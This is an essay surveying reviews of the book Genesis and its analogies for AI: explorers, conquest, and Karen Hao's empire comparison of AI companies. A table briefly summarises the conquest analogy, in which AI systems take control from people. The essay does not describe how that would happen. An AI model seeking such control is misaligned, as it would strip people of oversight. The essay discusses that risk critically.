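Both comparisons in *Genesis* cast AI as the actor. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao gives that role to people, likening AI companies to colonial powers. In her comparison, the companies take writing, art and personal data that belong to others, rely on badly paid workers, and justify this by promising progress for everyone. Her examples include Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text to help make OpenAI's models safer, and communities in Chile and Uruguay that opposed data centres because of the water they would use.

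Hao accepts that the companies do not use the open violence of the old empires, which is a large difference. Most users also choose to use AI, and governments can still regulate the companies. However, her comparison does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence, since anyone can check today what a data worker earns or whether a novelist agreed to the use of her books.

Each comparison gives humanity a different role. In the explorer comparison, humans are the people waiting at home for news, and in the conquest comparison they are the people watching from the beach. Hao divides humanity into those who own the ships and those who bear the burden of the voyages.

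| Comparison | Who acts | Who is harmed | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | AI systems that search for new knowledge | On the voyages, mainly the crew; with AI, whoever bears the cost of a failed experiment | Support the search, check the findings, and agree beforehand on when to turn back |
| Conquest | AI systems, perhaps with human allies | Everyone who loses control, including those allies | Limit what AI systems can decide, and cooperate with rivals before the systems are strong |
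| Empire | The companies that build and own AI | Data workers, writers and artists, and people who live near data centres | Require consent and fair pay, and limit the companies' power |

*Genesis* has a good defence against the charge that its chapter "Discovery" whitewashes the voyages. Every analogy leaves out parts of its source, and physicists who pictured the atom as a solar system did not have to account for moons. Leaving out conquest also suits the subject, since an AI system that discovers a theorem displaces no inhabitants and takes no one's land. *Genesis* also discusses conquest elsewhere, at the start of a chapter as long as "Discovery".

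But separating exploration from conquest obscures the fact that the explorers and the conquerors were often the same people. Before he sailed for Spain, Magellan served Portugal in Asia and took part in Afonso's capture of Malacca. He brought home an enslaved man, Enrique, who later interpreted for him in the Philippines. Charles sponsored Magellan and also received Cortés's letters from Mexico. In 1527, on Charles's orders, Cortés sent ships across the Pacific to look for survivors of Magellan's fleet and of a later expedition. Spain founded its first colony in the Philippines, on Cebu, in 1565, using ships sent from conquered Mexico.

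The two stories are about 70 pages apart, so a reader can admire the explorer and fear the conqueror without asking who paid for both. The same question applies to AI. Schmidt told NPR that AI companies are "trying to maximize their revenue" and that business should not cross the line into running the country. He was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, in 2014. In the explorer comparison, Google corresponds to Charles, who paid for the ships and had settled his share of the profits before they left.

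## What reviewers said

None of ten published reviews of *Genesis* discusses the comparison between AI and the explorers or faults the book for leaving out colonisation. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, comes closest. He complains about the historical stories at the start without naming any of them, and mentions the Aztecs in one neutral sentence. Schmidt's NPR interview covered them in more detail.

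Reviewers said more about the rest of Genesis than about the Age of Exploration comparison. Those who admired the book wrote mostly about Kissinger, diplomacy and the power of AI companies. Less enthusiastic reviewers asked what evidence supported its claims about AI.

### Endorsements

Publishers ask well-known people to praise a book before it comes out, and they don't print the refusals. Readers can therefore learn something about the authors' standing from who endorsed the book, but very little about the book itself.

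Prominent people endorsed *Genesis*. The New York Journal of Books review mentions Bill Gates and Condoleezza Rice, and Barnes & Noble lists others, including Mustafa Suleyman, James Manyika, Graham Allison and Ian Bremmer. Several of them had ties to Kissinger, Schmidt or Mundie. Gates co-founded Microsoft, where Mundie used to work. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and Manyika, a Google executive, both have links to Schmidt's old company. Allison wrote with Kissinger about AI arms control. The endorsers know a lot about AI or diplomacy and may well have meant their praise, but few people would say in public that a friend's last book was poor.

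The endorsements use the language of travel in the opposite way to the first chapter, "Discovery". Bremmer, a political scientist, calls the book "a roadmap for navigating our near-future", and Hachette, the publisher, describes it as charting a course "between blind faith and unjustified fear". In both phrases, people are the navigators and AI is the water they have to cross. These are stock expressions, so they are weak evidence of how anyone read the chapter. Bremmer also writes of "humanity's first encounter with a superior intelligence", which seems to put people closer to the position of Montezuma, who met the explorers, than to that of Magellan.

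### Trade reviews

Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine that helps bookshops and libraries decide what to order, reviewed the book three months before publication. Its reviewer called the book "warmed-over" and thought it added nothing significant to the debate. The reviewer wrote that the authors offered little evidence and based their claim that machines might become sentient only on faith in technological progress. The reviewer also thought they said too little about AI's known limitations, and called it "a vague cop-out" to advise developing AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions".

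The complaint about limitations is out of date. An AI system refuted the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expected too much. The complaint about evidence still holds, because a forecast that comes true may still have been a guess.

Library Journal's reviewer made a similar objection to the first part of the book, which contains "Discovery". That part presents AI as an unstoppable force that most people will soon be unable to comprehend, but the reviewer found no persuasive or scientific argument for this. The reviewer added that some readers may feel the book never gets beyond hypothesis. The comparison with explorers may contribute to this problem, since it takes up space that could have been used for an argument.

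Kirkus was kinder, with a verdict of "Astute if often oddball insights." Its reviewer mentioned the opening "worshipful tribute" to Kissinger, then skipped to the second chapter's comparison of AI with the human brain. The reviewer focused most on government, where a machine that always made the correct choice might offend elected leaders, who would have to surrender their own judgement, but appeal to autocrats.

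### Newspapers and journals

The New York Journal of Books published the most evenly mixed of the longer reviews. The reviewer admired the book's ambition but thought that it sometimes strayed into "techno-theological territory" and that respect for Kissinger had blunted its criticism. The reviewer also thought AI was moving so fast that some of the scenarios might already be dated. Unlike Publishers Weekly's reviewer, this one credited the authors with caution and quoted their admission that today's systems are "deeply flawed". Both reviewers could be right, since a book can admit that systems have flaws without explaining them. The review twice called the book *The Age of AI*, the title of the previous one.

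Coleman's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a favourable review in the journal American Diplomacy, is mainly about corporate power. Coleman, a retired US Navy officer, was most struck by the book's warning that a few companies could come to overshadow governments, particularly in the Global South, and he asks whether such companies are "quasi-sovereign entities". He draws parallels with nuclear power and the printing press, although his question would suit a discussion of the Dutch and English East India Companies, which raised armies and governed territory for profit.

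Coleman also reports that Kissinger wanted rules like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, while Schmidt and Mundie doubted that agreements could keep up with the technology. This fits what is known of the three men, though Coleman doesn't explain how he told their views apart in a jointly written book.

Ajit Balakrishnan, in Business Standard, wondered what yet another book on AI could offer him, but says his doubts vanished within ten minutes. That is hardly enough time to read Niall Ferguson's twelve-page foreword. One of the sentences he credits to Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, about the "benign and malign consequences" of technology, is Ferguson's, as a Goodreads reader correctly notes. Balakrishnan clearly read further, because he describes the later discussion of whether machines can learn human values such as dignity. But much of his confidence in the book comes from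 his reasoning that anything written by three such experienced people must be wise.

Smith, writing for The Times of Israel, is also favourable but pays more attention to the authors' interests, which he warns may colour their optimism. He discloses that Ferguson and the publisher arranged his advance copy. He wants AI companies to hire historians and philosophers, and quotes Kissinger's remark from 1968 that "You have to know what history is relevant." That remark is a good test for a book that begins with Magellan, but Smith does not ask whether Magellan's history is relevant to AI.

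*Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) is the most searching of the favourable reviews. Reiss had been the chief American negotiator with North Korea over its nuclear programme. He also knew Kissinger, who was chancellor of the College of William and Mary while Reiss worked there, according to *World View* (2025), a Lake Placid News column that mostly retells Reiss's review.

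Reiss accepts the book's account of the problems but doubts its solutions. The book proposes an international body to license the facilities where companies produce AI. Reiss asks how this body would punish violators, and whether a member state could claim the benefits of AI and then use them to suppress dissent. The book also proposes that the United States and China manage the dangers together. He thinks this is unlikely, and adds that other countries might refuse to accept a subordinate position for ever. Hachette's page for the book quotes his closing words, "an impassioned warning and an urgent challenge", but omits his doubts.

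### Losey and McCluskey

Losey is "happy to recommend" *Genesis*, which he calls a red flag, an outline of solutions and a beacon of hope. He had mixed feelings about Kissinger because of the Vietnam War, but Schmidt's many promotional videos persuaded him to try the book. He finds it hard going, especially the passages on strategy and philosophy, though these are his main reason for recommending it. In his conclusion, he also admires Kissinger for escaping Nazi Germany, helping to liberate a concentration camp, and being determined to keep writing until the last days of his life.

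McCluskey found the book frustrating and its style "peculiarly alien". He wrote that the opening "meanders through historical vignettes" whose relevance he could not see. On AI, he thought the book was mostly right that it matters enormously but too vague about why. He could not tell whether the book treats human extinction as worse than the end of democracy. He also distrusted a passage that counts down the years, months, weeks and days to the first superintelligence, because it implies that people could predict the date of its arrival. He did find one idea clear and new, that armies may target people less in future wars because people will no longer affect the result.

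Losey and McCluskey disagree most directly about the book's account of current AI. Losey found those parts "fairly easy and beautifully explained", while McCluskey thought them the weakest in the book. Genesis predicts a phase when machine intelligence will resemble that of animals. McCluskey replies that this was plausible for the best systems of 2021 or 2022, but that newer ones were more like human children. He also says Genesis treats "groundedness", a reliable link between a system's representations and reality, as a live research problem when people in the field increasingly regarded it as solved. This example is more debatable, since chatbots were still inventing facts when he wrote. But his general point that the account is out of date is convincing, and he offers a likely cause, the long gap between Kissinger's writing and publication. Losey was judging how clear the explanations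 were, which doesn't depend on whether they were up to date.

Losey describes the authors' view of linking brains to computers more accurately than McCluskey does. McCluskey says they are cautiously optimistic about it, which makes them sound keener than they are because it leaves out their objection to extreme redesign of the human body. Losey quotes that objection.

Despite his complaints, McCluskey calls the book "somewhat important". It refers to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, without criticising them. He expects this to lead some political and military leaders to take those dangers more seriously because it comes from Kissinger. He recommends the book to people who trust Kissinger's forecasts far more than those of people connected with technology companies. Two of the book's three authors have such connections, and one of them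 won Losey over.

McCluskey's prediction about leaders is plausible but would be very hard to test, because AI systems became much more capable after 2024, and that alone could have made officials more worried.

### Who noticed the explorers

The critics mostly chose other parts of history.

| Review | Verdict | Comparisons from history |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Unfavourable | None |
| Library Journal | Cool | None |
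| Kirkus | Mostly favourable | None |
| New York Journal of Books | Mixed | The Enlightenment |
| Coleman | Favourable | Nuclear power, the printing press |
| Balakrishnan | Favourable | The world wars, nuclear weapons |
| Smith | Favourable | Nuclear weapons, the Enlightenment |
| Reiss | Favourable, but doubtful about the remedies | The approach of war in 1914 and 1939, nuclear weapons |
| Losey | Favourable | None, though he tells Kissinger's wartime story at length |
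| McCluskey | Mixed | The Aztecs and the conquistadors |

Nuclear technology appears in four of the ten reviews, probably because the reviewers treated *Genesis* as Kissinger's book. A trade reviewer with only a paragraph to write could easily skip "Discovery". The critics' silence about the explorer comparison therefore doesn't show that they found it sound, but it would be unfair to call its omission of colonies a common complaint among reviewers. The ten reviews do not include two later pieces, Trevor Quirk's "Perplexity" in The Hedgehog Review and James Lockhart's review in International Affairs, both from 2025.

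Ordinary readers were more likely to mention the explorers. On Goodreads, the book has almost 1,500 ratings, averaging about 3.5 stars out of five, and three of the roughly thirty reviews on the first page mention exploration. One reader liked the "vivid examples" from the Age of Discovery and Norse myth because they made the ideas clearer. Another complained, as McCluskey had, that the book meandered through history. On NetGalley, where publishers offer advance copies, a reader who greatly admired the chapters on politics and security was "occasionally impatient" with the introductory ones. Impatience with the opening thus recurs in a few reviews, and it concerns pace rather than what the stories leave out.

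Three readers mention exploration. The angriest, Michael Winkler, quotes the book's phrase "third age of discovery", which supports survival8's account of the chapter's three ages. He calls the authors "architects of domination" and Kissinger a warmonger, but even he does not connect the domination with the explorers.

Two readers made criticisms closer to Karen Hao's comparison of AI companies with empires. One objected that *Genesis* uses "we" and "our" as if AI would affect all communities equally. The other wished that *Genesis* had examined the power of profit-making companies, and recommended *Feeding the Machine*, a book about the hidden workers behind AI. Both wrote about the present without mentioning the colonial past.

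The remaining reader, who signs himself Andrew, says that "Discovery" also discusses funding, which the longer summaries of the chapter leave out. In his account, states and wealthy patrons once supported the great polymaths, Shackleton's Antarctic expedition shows the shift to private funding, and private companies now pay for most AI in the West. If he is right, Genesis does address who pays for exploration, at least in its opening chapter. Shackleton's example is less private than it sounds, however, because the British government gave him £20,000 towards the heavy debts from his 1907 to 1909 expedition.
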